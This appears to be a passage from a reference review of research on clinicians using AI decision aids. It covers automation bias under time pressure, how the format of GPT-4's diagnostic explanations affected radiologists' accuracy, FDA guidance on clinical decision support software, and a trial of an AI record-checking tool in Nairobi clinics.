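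In experiments with time limits, people in a hurry do worse on their own and often rely more on the AI, but it is much less certain that they accept more of its mistakes. None of the experiments compared hurried and unhurried clinicians using a language model, so the most direct evidence comes from other kinds of AI.

Time pressure can greatly impair unaided judgment. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. The timed questions were somewhat harder, but adjusting for this raised the timed score only to 56.5%. LLMs' scores on the same kinds of questions fell less, from 76.9% to 67.5%. The trainees didn't have access to the models' answers.

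### Ten seconds to judge a tumour

Before a laboratory looks for mutations in a tumour, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the share is too low, the test can miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists give a percentage after a brief look at the tissue, and they often disagree.

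*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested how a deadline affects the use of AI. Twenty-eight experts, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images without AI. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

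The AI was an object detector, not a generative model. It marked each cell in an image as a tumour cell or another kind, and the percentage came from its count. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the researchers didn't have to introduce errors themselves.

To measure automation bias, the team used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted a case of automation bias when the expert's first estimate was on the right side of the cut-off, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. For example, suppose 15% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. A pathologist first estimates 20%, then sees the AI's estimate of 45% and changes their own to 35%. The laboratory would then sequence a sample with too few tumour cells for a reliable result.

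This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates that experts made with the AI, or about 7%. That rate can't be compared directly with the 54% in the eardrum study, which is the share of right answers that participants gave up when the AI was wrong. The 560 estimates also include those for which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. Calculated the same way, the rate in the eardrum study would be about 3%.

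Some of the 38 cases may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different numbers, and a change from 24% to 26% is enough to cross the cut-off. A group that did both rounds without AI would have shown how often this happens by chance.

### What the deadline changed

In March 2026 the team published a fuller analysis of the same experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*. The table combines the main results. Errors are in percentage points, so an estimate of 35% for a sample with 15% tumour cells has an error of 20 points.

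| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right answers given up for wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Automation bias was no more frequent under the deadline, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 10%.

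When experts did follow wrong advice, their errors were larger under the deadline, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the errors varied widely within each group of 19 and the team ran no statistical test on the difference. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the deadline could have made the errors anywhere from 4 points smaller to 21 points larger. Time pressure also had no significant overall effect on accuracy across all the estimates with and without AI.

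The rise in reliance is better established. The reliance score rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. The score measures how far an expert moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. For example, an expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's estimate of 40% and then changed theirs to 30% would score 0.5.

The score ignores the direction of the change, so an expert who went from 20% to 10% after seeing the AI's 40% would score 0.25 despite having moved away from the advice. Hasty estimates probably vary more, which could raise the score without any extra trust in the AI. Another analysis in *Stuck on Suggestions* does account for direction. Under the deadline, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The paper includes no test of whether those changes could be due to chance,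 but they agree with the score.

Experts with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had felt surer of their first estimates. Experts who felt surer while using the AI relied on it more. The AI also raised confidence overall, from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. Hospitals should therefore be careful about treating a clinician's confidence in an AI-assisted answer as a sign that she has checked it.

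Hurried experts with the AI were, on average, closer to the truth than unhurried experts without it (12.2 points off against 13.6). Practice may explain part of this, because the round with the AI always came second. But when experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% cut-off, they corrected 29 mistakes and made 38 new ones. Both results can hold because many improvements in accuracy don't change a decision. For example, moving an estimate from 50% to 60% when the truth is 65% reduces the average error, but the laboratory would run the test at either estimate.

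Time pressure doesn't seem to worsen every bias. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same 28 experts to study confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Experts followed the AI more closely when it repeated their own mistake. The deadline appeared to weaken this tendency, even though it increased overall reliance on the AI.

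### Faces shown for two seconds

An experiment outside medicine had more participants and a more accurate AI. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 members of the public whether two photographs showed the same person, a routine task for passport officers. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and participants were told this in the instructions.

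The researchers report the averages of first and final answers, from which the second column follows.

| Viewing time | First answer right | Final answer right | Answers changed | Relative drop in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |

As in the pathology experiment, people under more time pressure made more mistakes on their own and followed the AI more. Part of the increase in following is almost automatic, because someone who makes more mistakes will disagree more often with an accurate system and so has more chances to switch to its answer.

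The last column suggests that people with less time also accepted more of the system's errors, but the differences could be due to chance. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, because more would have made it unrealistically inaccurate. Any realistic test of a good AI has this problem. If a tool is wrong in one case out of 20, researchers need a great many cases or clinicians to measure how people respond to its errors.

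Participants were most likely to follow a wrong answer when they had been guessing. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time after a guess and 7% of the time when they had felt sure. A hurried doctor working outside her specialty may have to guess more often.

### Advice before or after a first answer

Results from other experiments seem to conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two such experiments. In one, people saw an AI's prediction at the start of the task, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, people answered alone before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to accept it.

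The two results are compatible if hurried people tend to anchor, staying close to whichever answer comes first, the AI's or their own. The pathology experiment is consistent with this, since the AI's estimate was on the screen while the experts made their second judgment. The face experiment fits less well, because participants answered first and still switched more when hurried. But the researchers limited only how long participants could see the faces, so participants had a weak first impression and unlimited time to reconsider it.

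If hurried clinicians stick to their first answer, hiding AI drafts of patient messages until they have judged the case would protect them from bad advice but also make good advice less useful. It may also slow them down. In a third experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues cite, people under time pressure were faster and about as accurate when they saw the AI's advice first. None of these three experiments used experts.

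Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other practitioners a limited time to decide whether patients in 12 simulated trauma cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a display summarized the patient's information as it came in. In others it also gave a recommendation at the end, after many clinicians had formed a view. The researchers simulated the display's AI so they could control what it recommended.

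Clinicians made more correct decisions with the AI summary and recommendation together than without AI, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, and neither version slowed them down. Every condition had a time limit, so the experiment does not show how much time pressure changes clinicians' use of AI advice.

### When relying more is reasonable

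Greater reliance on AI can be reasonable. In the face experiment, copying every answer from the system would have made a participant right 92.3% of the time, far more often than participants were at any viewing time. They lost accuracy mostly by overruling the system when it was right. The scores in *The PERFORM Study* also suggest that a time limit widens the gap between doctors and models, which gives a hurried doctor more reason to follow the advice.

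When hurried clinicians rely more on AI, they adopt more of its errors but make fewer of their own. Total errors can rise or fall, depending on how accurate the AI is on the cases at hand. Hurry is most dangerous when the AI is confidently wrong about something the clinician would have got right with another minute.

The other half of the argument, that clinicians don't have time to check, may matter more for language models than for the AI in these experiments. In the pathology task, the AI's output was mainly a number, and the expert could check it against the image they were already looking at, so ten seconds may be nearly enough. Reading a chatbot's answer can take a minute, and the facts needed to check it may be in another part of the record. A deadline that did little damage in the pathology task could therefore leave no time to check a chatbot's answer.

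Mentioning time pressure to a language model can also change its advice. *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning* tested an LLM on short patient cases with prompts describing high or low time pressure. Under high pressure, the model proposed about one fewer test per case. When the prompt also told it to be economical instead of putting safety first, the average fell from 3.0 tests to just under 2. The effect on diagnosis was small, since the right diagnosis was always among the model's first five. But a doctor who types "quickly, I have two minutes" may get a shorter list of tests without realizing that her wording shortened it.

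### Suggestions during a consultation

An AI that makes suggestions while the doctor talks to the patient seems suited to clinicians who have no time to stop and type. The closest experiment to this kind of use is the Spanish trial described in the previous section, in which doctors' errors overlapped with the AI's. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. It transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to do.

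Cusacovich and colleagues let doctors submit up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. The doctors' first choice was also right more often with the assistant (57% compared with 47.8%), but that difference could be due to chance. The team chose difficult cases and did not let the doctors look anything up, so the benefit would probably be smaller in an ordinary clinic.

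In the trial, the rate of wrong diagnoses shared by doctors and the assistant was 17 points higher when doctors could see its suggestion. This is a possible sign of overreliance, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle whether the assistant misled them. The plausible range runs from a 3-point fall to a 37-point rise.

The benefit came almost entirely from the harder half of the cases. In the easiest quarter, doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant than without it. Part of that gap may not be real, because the researchers classed a case as easy if the doctors without the assistant had got it right. Some of those doctors were presumably lucky, and another group would have done worse on the same cases with or without help. If the effect is real, it matters for busy clinics, where most cases are easier than the ones in this trial.

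Consultations averaged 35 seconds longer with the assistant (364 seconds, compared with 329 without it). Over 25 patients, that adds about 15 minutes, nearly as much as ambient scribes saved per day in the five-hospital study. A doctor on a fixed schedule would have to make up that time, perhaps by reading the assistant's suggestions less carefully.

The doctors had no deadline, but the researchers checked whether workload affected the assistant's benefit. The benefit seemed smaller when a doctor had completed more consultations in the previous two hours, and larger towards the end of each doctor's 20 cases. If tiredness were the explanation, the benefit should probably have changed in the same direction in both analyses. Neither result was statistically significant, and the researchers did not assign workload at random.

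### Stress, fatigue and interruption

The pathology and face experiments varied only time. *Stuck on Suggestions* acknowledges that its countdown captures only one part of clinical stress. In a real laboratory, the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting, and it adds to poor sleep, worry and friction with colleagues. The doctors in the Spanish trial worked from home and were told to find a quiet place without interruptions.

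A deadline may be a poor substitute for these other conditions. A rested pathologist can give an image her full attention even if she has only ten seconds, while a doctor at the end of a night shift may have ten minutes and still not notice that a drug is missing. Stress could also have the opposite effect on reliance. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance services, cites research in which stress led people to reject correct solutions and to fall back on simple rules.

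*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 professionals. None used a validated instrument to measure automation bias or the burden of checking the AI's output. The review therefore offers some evidence on whether clinicians feel less burdened, but it can't show whether they have stopped checking the output for errors.

Most studies of LLMs in emergency departments and intensive care units compare a model with doctors or with other models, instead of testing doctors who use one. Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*, compared ChatGPT and Gemini with physicians in deciding who could leave intensive care. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* compared the diagnoses that models made from the records of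 past emergency patients.

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared ChatGPT with two intensive care specialists in predicting a dangerous loss of blood supply to the brain after bleeding around it. The model did about as well as the specialists in the main analysis, but its confidence score, like those in the triage tests, did not reliably show whether it was right.

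*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* surveyed clinicians in a network of emergency departments before and after it introduced an ambient scribe that uses generative AI. Average workload on a standard questionnaire fell from 72.1 to 31.9. This is weak evidence that the scribe reduced workload, because only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the first survey and 15 the second, and they were mostly different people. All 15 used the scribe, and clinicians who disliked it may not have replied.

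Two studies of simulated emergencies measured workload more carefully, but they tested other kinds of decision aids. In *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, trauma teams reported about the same workload and mental stress with the software as without it. In *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork*, teams treated a simulated cardiac arrest. Leaders who used the system reported much less mental demand and frustration than leaders who used a pocket card, but they did not feel significantly less rushed.

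Researchers could measure the effects of fatigue and interruption by giving the same clinicians AI-written notes with planted errors at the start and end of a night shift, and interrupting them at random while they read. The share of errors caught in each condition would replace an assumption in the relation at the start of this reference with a measured number. The study would also show whether tired or interrupted clinicians miss a larger share of omissions than of hallucinations.

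## Which form of explanation helps a physician check an answer

To check a diagnosis from a language model, a doctor needs to know what it is based on. The model can give reasons with its answer in many formats. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them in a randomized experiment with radiologists.

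### One patient, three answers

The 101 US radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of experience and took part online in late 2025. Each diagnosed 20 cases from an image quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case had about 55 words of history and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw an answer, in one of three formats, that an early 2024 version of GPT-4 wrote from the same text and images. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

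One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and signs of cancer in the liver, lymph nodes and spine. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and get tissue for a diagnosis. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye.

| Format | Average length | GPT-4's answer for this patient |
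|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 63 words | Cancer that has spread, probably from the right eye, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma" (a kind of uveal melanoma) |
| Ranked list | 209 words | Metastatic carcinoma, then orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumor, orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis, with brief arguments for or against each |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | Melanoma of the eye that has spread, with six points in support, such as the long blindness and the masses in the liver |

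None of the five entries in the list is melanoma. The step-by-step answer names the right cancer, but one of its six points is misleading. That point is headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the case includes no tissue result. The only support given under the heading is that surgeons often remove an eye because of severe melanoma. A radiologist who skimmed the headings could think that a laboratory had already confirmed the diagnosis.

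### Accuracy by format

The table gives a range where the figure depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct, as well as on whether its diagnosis was. For the list, following GPT-4 means giving its first entry.

| Format | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over the control group, in points (95% interval) | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
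| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first entry), 80% (any entry) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step format clearly improved radiologists' accuracy compared with working without AI. Radiologists who saw it were also more accurate than those who saw the short answer (by 7.2 points) or the list (by 9.7 points).

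The list did badly even though doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. The right diagnosis came first in 13 of the 20 cases and second in three. It never came third, fourth or fifth, so the last three entries gave the radiologists more to read without adding a right answer.

The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose a format by asking its doctors which they preferred could easily miss the difference.

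### Did the reasoning help radiologists find errors?

Spitzer and colleagues argue that a physician who can see the reasoning behind a diagnosis can compare it with what she knows and reject the diagnosis if it doesn't follow. A list of possible diagnoses gives her less reasoning for each one, and it may also stop her from thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. They cite older research in which people who saw more branches of a diagram were less likely to notice that others were missing.

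The results support the criticism of the list better than the case for step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was much safer than the list, but it didn't help radiologists catch errors any better than a short answer with almost no explanation. They followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with the short answer (25–31%).

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the short answer must then come mostly from the cases in which GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 diagnosed one more case out of 20 correctly when asked to reason step by step. If radiologists were right in about 90% of cases with right advice and at most 30% with wrong advice, that one diagnosis would raise their average accuracy by 3 to 4.5 points, about half of the 7.2-point difference. Radiologists also followed right advice somewhat more often when it came with reasoning, which could explain much of the rest.

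The radiologists followed a right diagnosis about as often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94% of cases) as when it was correct (91%), which is another reason to doubt that they checked the reasoning closely. Based on the published percentages, about half of GPT-4's right diagnoses in this format seem to have come with a faulty explanation. Some radiologists may have noticed the faults and accepted the diagnosis anyway because they could see that it was right.

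Two of the study's checks gave different results. The step-by-step format still did better than the others after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant advantage when the analysis was limited to cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, accuracy was 94% with the step-by-step format, 96% with the list and 90% with the short answer. Given such high accuracy, GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them, so this second check provides little evidence about how well each format exposes errors.

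The list and the step-by-step answer are both longer than the short answer, the list because it names more diagnoses and the step-by-step answer because it gives more reasons. When the team adjusted for text length and the time radiologists took, the gap between the step-by-step answer and the short answer shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5. The adjustment may remove part of a real effect, since reasons add length and take time to read.

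A cleaner experiment would fix the diagnosis in advance, right or wrong, and vary the number of diagnoses, the reasons and the length one at a time. It should also record how often unaided radiologists give the same wrong diagnosis, as the Spanish trial did for family doctors.

### Explanations that make a wrong answer convincing

A language model produces its explanation the same way it produces its answer, so it can write fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which the explanations did not reflect how the model had reached its decision. An explanation can still be useful if it points to facts that the reader can check, such as whether the patient's eye had been blind for years. But like a note or a summary, it can leave out a crucial fact.

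Some evidence suggests that explanations help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports an experiment in which physicians diagnosed X-rays more accurately when the advice came with a mark on the part of the image it was based on. However, the original paper's title refers to "correct explainable AI advice", so the result may not hold when the advice is wrong.

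Advice without explanation may have little effect. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a trial in Copenhagen in which software analyzed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a cardiac arrest. The software missed fewer cases than the dispatchers and was faster, but dispatchers who got its alerts did not recognize significantly more cases. They had no way to judge whether an alert was right, which Hildt considers a plausible reason for the result. However, nobody studied why the dispatchers ignored the alerts, and the many false alarms may also have contributed.

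Other evidence suggests that explanations can mislead. In the dermatology study described earlier, physicians who had the right answer abandoned it far more often when they thought a cited source supported the system's wrong answer. Citations make an answer easier to check, but they also make it more persuasive to someone who doesn't check it. In the radiology experiment, every entry on the list came with a justification, yet radiologists still followed the first entry in most cases where it was wrong.

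Highlighted evidence also has problems. In medical imaging, it usually takes the form of a saliency map, which colours the parts of a scan that contributed most to the AI's result. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of text explanations and saliency maps, cites earlier work suggesting that such methods may help less than people had expected. Hildt gives an example in which researchers applied the same explanation method to three models that predict Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Each model was more than 82% accurate, but the method highlighted partly different brain regions for each. A doctor who saw only one of these maps could easily mistake it for a fact about the disease.

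A test of explanations should include wrong advice and measure accuracy as well as trust, because an explanation that increases trust in right and wrong advice equally does not help physicians tell them apart. Prinster, Mahmood and Huang (2024), in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, used such a design with 220 physicians. They varied whether the advice was correct, the AI's stated confidence, and whether the explanation concerned the particular case or the AI in general. The type of explanation affected both performance and trust, as the title states.

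### Stating what is uncertain

In its list of diagnoses for the eye patient, GPT-4 labeled metastatic carcinoma "most likely" and sarcoidosis "least likely". It did not calculate explicit probabilities to rank the diagnoses, though the labels look like the result of a calculation. Metastatic carcinoma was wrong, and nothing in the list indicated that the correct diagnosis might be missing.

A physician can use a percentage or a coloured light to judge how much to doubt an answer, but not where to look for the error. For the eye patient, a more useful statement would be: "There is no tissue result yet. It could show whether this cancer started in the eye or spread there from elsewhere." A physician who reads this knows that the question is open and which result to wait for. The model might still identify the wrong missing information, or overlook what matters, so tests of such statements need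 to include wrong diagnoses too.

Hunton and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask whether the reasons in an answer support its conclusion, and then check the advice against an independent source. The first check needs no other document, so it may be the only one a busy doctor has time for. It would show the doctor that the text under the "Pathological Confirmation" heading doesn't confirm anything, but it would not reveal an invented fact if the argument built on it were consistent.

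### A minute of reading

At 225 words a minute, the reading speed used earlier, the short answer takes about 17 seconds to read, the step-by-step reasoning 50 and the list 56. Over 20 cases, reading the reasoning instead of the short answer would add about 11 minutes. A radiologist at a desk may be able to spare that time, but an emergency doctor with two minutes to make a decision would spend almost half of them reading the reasoning before starting to check the answer.

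The radiology experiment did not test what happens under such pressure, because radiologists had to spend at least ten seconds on each case and could take as long as they wanted. The trauma experiment in the previous section had a time limit, but it did not compare different explanations of the same recommendation.

A hurried doctor may read only the diagnosis. The step-by-step format would then work much like the short answer, and its length might even reassure her that the answer was thorough. It might help to put the diagnosis, the strongest reason for it and the most important missing fact in the first two lines, with the rest one click away. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a time limit and counting how many wrong diagnoses the radiologists reject in each format.

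### A legal test based on independent review

How US law treats clinical software also depends on whether a professional can check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued the current text on 29 January.

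Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

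A product that analysed scans, as GPT-4 did in the radiology experiment, would fail the first criterion however good its explanations were. The fourth criterion matters for software that works from text, such as a chatbot that suggests diagnoses from a doctor's notes.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the method behind the software, the data it relies on and the results of clinical studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and any unknowns, such as a missing test result. The FDA also advises developers to avoid information overload by showing the most important information first, with more detail available. This is close to the two-line format suggested above.

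In a March 2026 public briefing for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA official said that LLM-based software may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. It is less clear what counts as the basis of an LLM's recommendation. A doctor can review a guideline and the patient's test results but not the computation that produced the text, and the model's explanation of that computation may be wrong.

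According to the FDA, software that lists possible diagnoses, even in ranked order, can meet the third criterion, while software that gives one specific diagnosis does not. (The agency does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.) The rule could therefore encourage developers to use lists, the format with which radiologists in the experiment most often followed wrong advice. One experiment with lists of five is too little evidence to change the rule, but it is a good reason to test lists before assuming that they protect a doctor's judgment.

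### Time-critical decisions

The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. Such software, including alarms for sepsis or stroke, remains a medical device under FDA oversight. For example, software that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain may avoid enforcement, but the same software for acute back pain after an accident would not.

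The boundary is less clear in other cases. The guidance treats a prediction of a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as time-critical, but the FDA official said at the briefing that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours is. Use in acute care does not settle the question either. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, criticizes the FDA for still not explaining when a decision counts as time-critical, and for not addressing AI or software for patients in the guidance. The current text mentions AI only as one example of a method that developers might describe. It also says that software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, and refers developers to other policies.

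Another law firm, Cooley, questions the FDA's evidence in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It points out that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. This criticism is partly right. The guidance states that automation bias increases in urgent situations, but the deadline in the pathology experiment did not make it more frequent. However, the FDA's rule does not depend on that claim, because a doctor with no time to read an explanation can't use it to check the answer.

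Lawyers also object to how the FDA made the changes. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the January revision without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

The blog post *Clinical decision support* (Docnotes, 2026) raises the concern that the guidance is too permissive. It argues that the revision lets more sophisticated software operate without FDA oversight if the software avoids urgent decisions and explains its output well enough, even though explanations will vary in quality and automation bias is real. The criterion also concerns the developer's intended use, so a doctor could still use a product meant for non-urgent decisions during an emergency.

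Under the guidance, developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation, but at the briefing the FDA said it had no specific recommendations for such tests. A developer could run the timed experiment suggested above with its own product's explanations. Asking users whether an explanation helps would not be enough, as the radiologists' answers show.

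## A decision aid in Nairobi's primary care clinics

In most of the cases so far, a clinician has to find the mistakes in a model's writing. With AI Consult, a tool in clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, the clinician examines the patient and writes the record, and a language model checks it for mistakes. She has to form her own view before any AI advice appears, which ought to reduce anchoring on that advice.

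The clinics belong to Penda Health, a company whose 16 sites see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years, spend a fourth year as supervised interns, and then often work without a senior colleague to consult. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report what happened when Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians.

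### A check after each step

AI Consult runs in the background of the clinics' EHR. It checks the record at five points: the main complaint and vital signs, the clinical notes, the tests ordered, the diagnosis, and the medicines. When the clinician moves on from one of these fields, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The prompt includes instructions for that step, local guidelines and a few worked examples. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

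- Green appears as a tick and means the model found no concerns.
- Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red opens a pop-up about a possible safety problem. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the record unchanged.

These colours grade the clinician's work, whereas the coloured light in the second Lahore trial rated confidence in the AI's advice.

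Penda took several attempts to find the right moment for a check. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, ran only when the clinician requested a check. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, clinicians had to press a button and choose one of four prompts. They used that version in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried automatic checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

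### A child with anaemia

In one published example, a child aged two and a half had vomited four times. The clinician noted an inflamed throat and ordered a blood count and a strep test. The strep test was negative, and the blood count showed a haemoglobin of 9.9 g/dL and unusually small red blood cells, which together indicate a form of anaemia. The clinician entered one diagnosis, acute bacterial tonsillitis.

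A red pop-up then appeared with a message that the diagnosis did not address the anaemia. It recommended reconsidering the diagnosis, investigating causes such as iron deficiency, considering further tests, and including anaemia in the treatment plan. The clinician added diagnoses of vomiting and iron deficiency anaemia.

The alert corrected an omission, but the final record still has two weaknesses. The alert did not flag the diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis, despite the negative strep test. The clinician also recorded iron deficiency as the cause, although the alert had only suggested investigating it and the record contains no iron test. Iron deficiency is common in young children, but inherited blood disorders can also make red cells small.

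### Fewer errors in the records

Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use AI Consult. After some left, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579, a discrepancy too small to affect the results.

To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated four parts of each record from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The approximate error rates in the table are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and its estimates of the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

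| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with it | Difference in points | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 8.8 | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 3.6 | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 5.5 | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 7.2 | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The tool therefore prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Raters still found a treatment error in about half of visits with the tool, though many of these were presumably minor, since prescribing an unnecessarily broad antibiotic could count as an error. The result for tests was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for similarities between visits with the same clinician.

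The raters could judge only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote more. By the end of the study, their typical note had about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who always examines the abdomen, but records it only when an alert prompts her, would appear to improve without changing how she examines patients. Fuller notes could explain part of the large reduction in history errors. They are a weaker explanation for the difference in prescriptions, though they can also make a prescription look better justified. Raters called prescriptions inappropriate in 52.3% of visits with the tool and 59.4% without.

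The tool caught the omission of anaemia in this child, but the study found no sign that it reduced such omissions overall. Raters, whose form gave anaemia as an example, found that a relevant additional diagnosis was missing in 27.0% of visits with the tool and 26.7% without it.

Patients also reported no clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

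OpenAI paid for this study of its own model, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten worked at Penda. The blinding made it harder for these interests to influence the ratings. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with agreement scores of 0.22 to 0.29 out of 1. This disagreement makes the error rates uncertain, but it is more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one.

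### The first month and the next seven weeks

At first, clinicians mostly left the red alerts unresolved. Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one step was still red at its last check. For comparison, the software ran the same checks for clinicians without the tool but hid the results. At the start, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. The rate later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

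GPT-4o remained the default model throughout, but Penda changed almost everything around it. When many clinicians used the tool at once, responses arrived too late to be useful, so Penda rewrote the software until responses took under three seconds on average. Penda also revised the prompts so that the tool stopped asking for tests the clinics did not have and for history they did not routinely collect.

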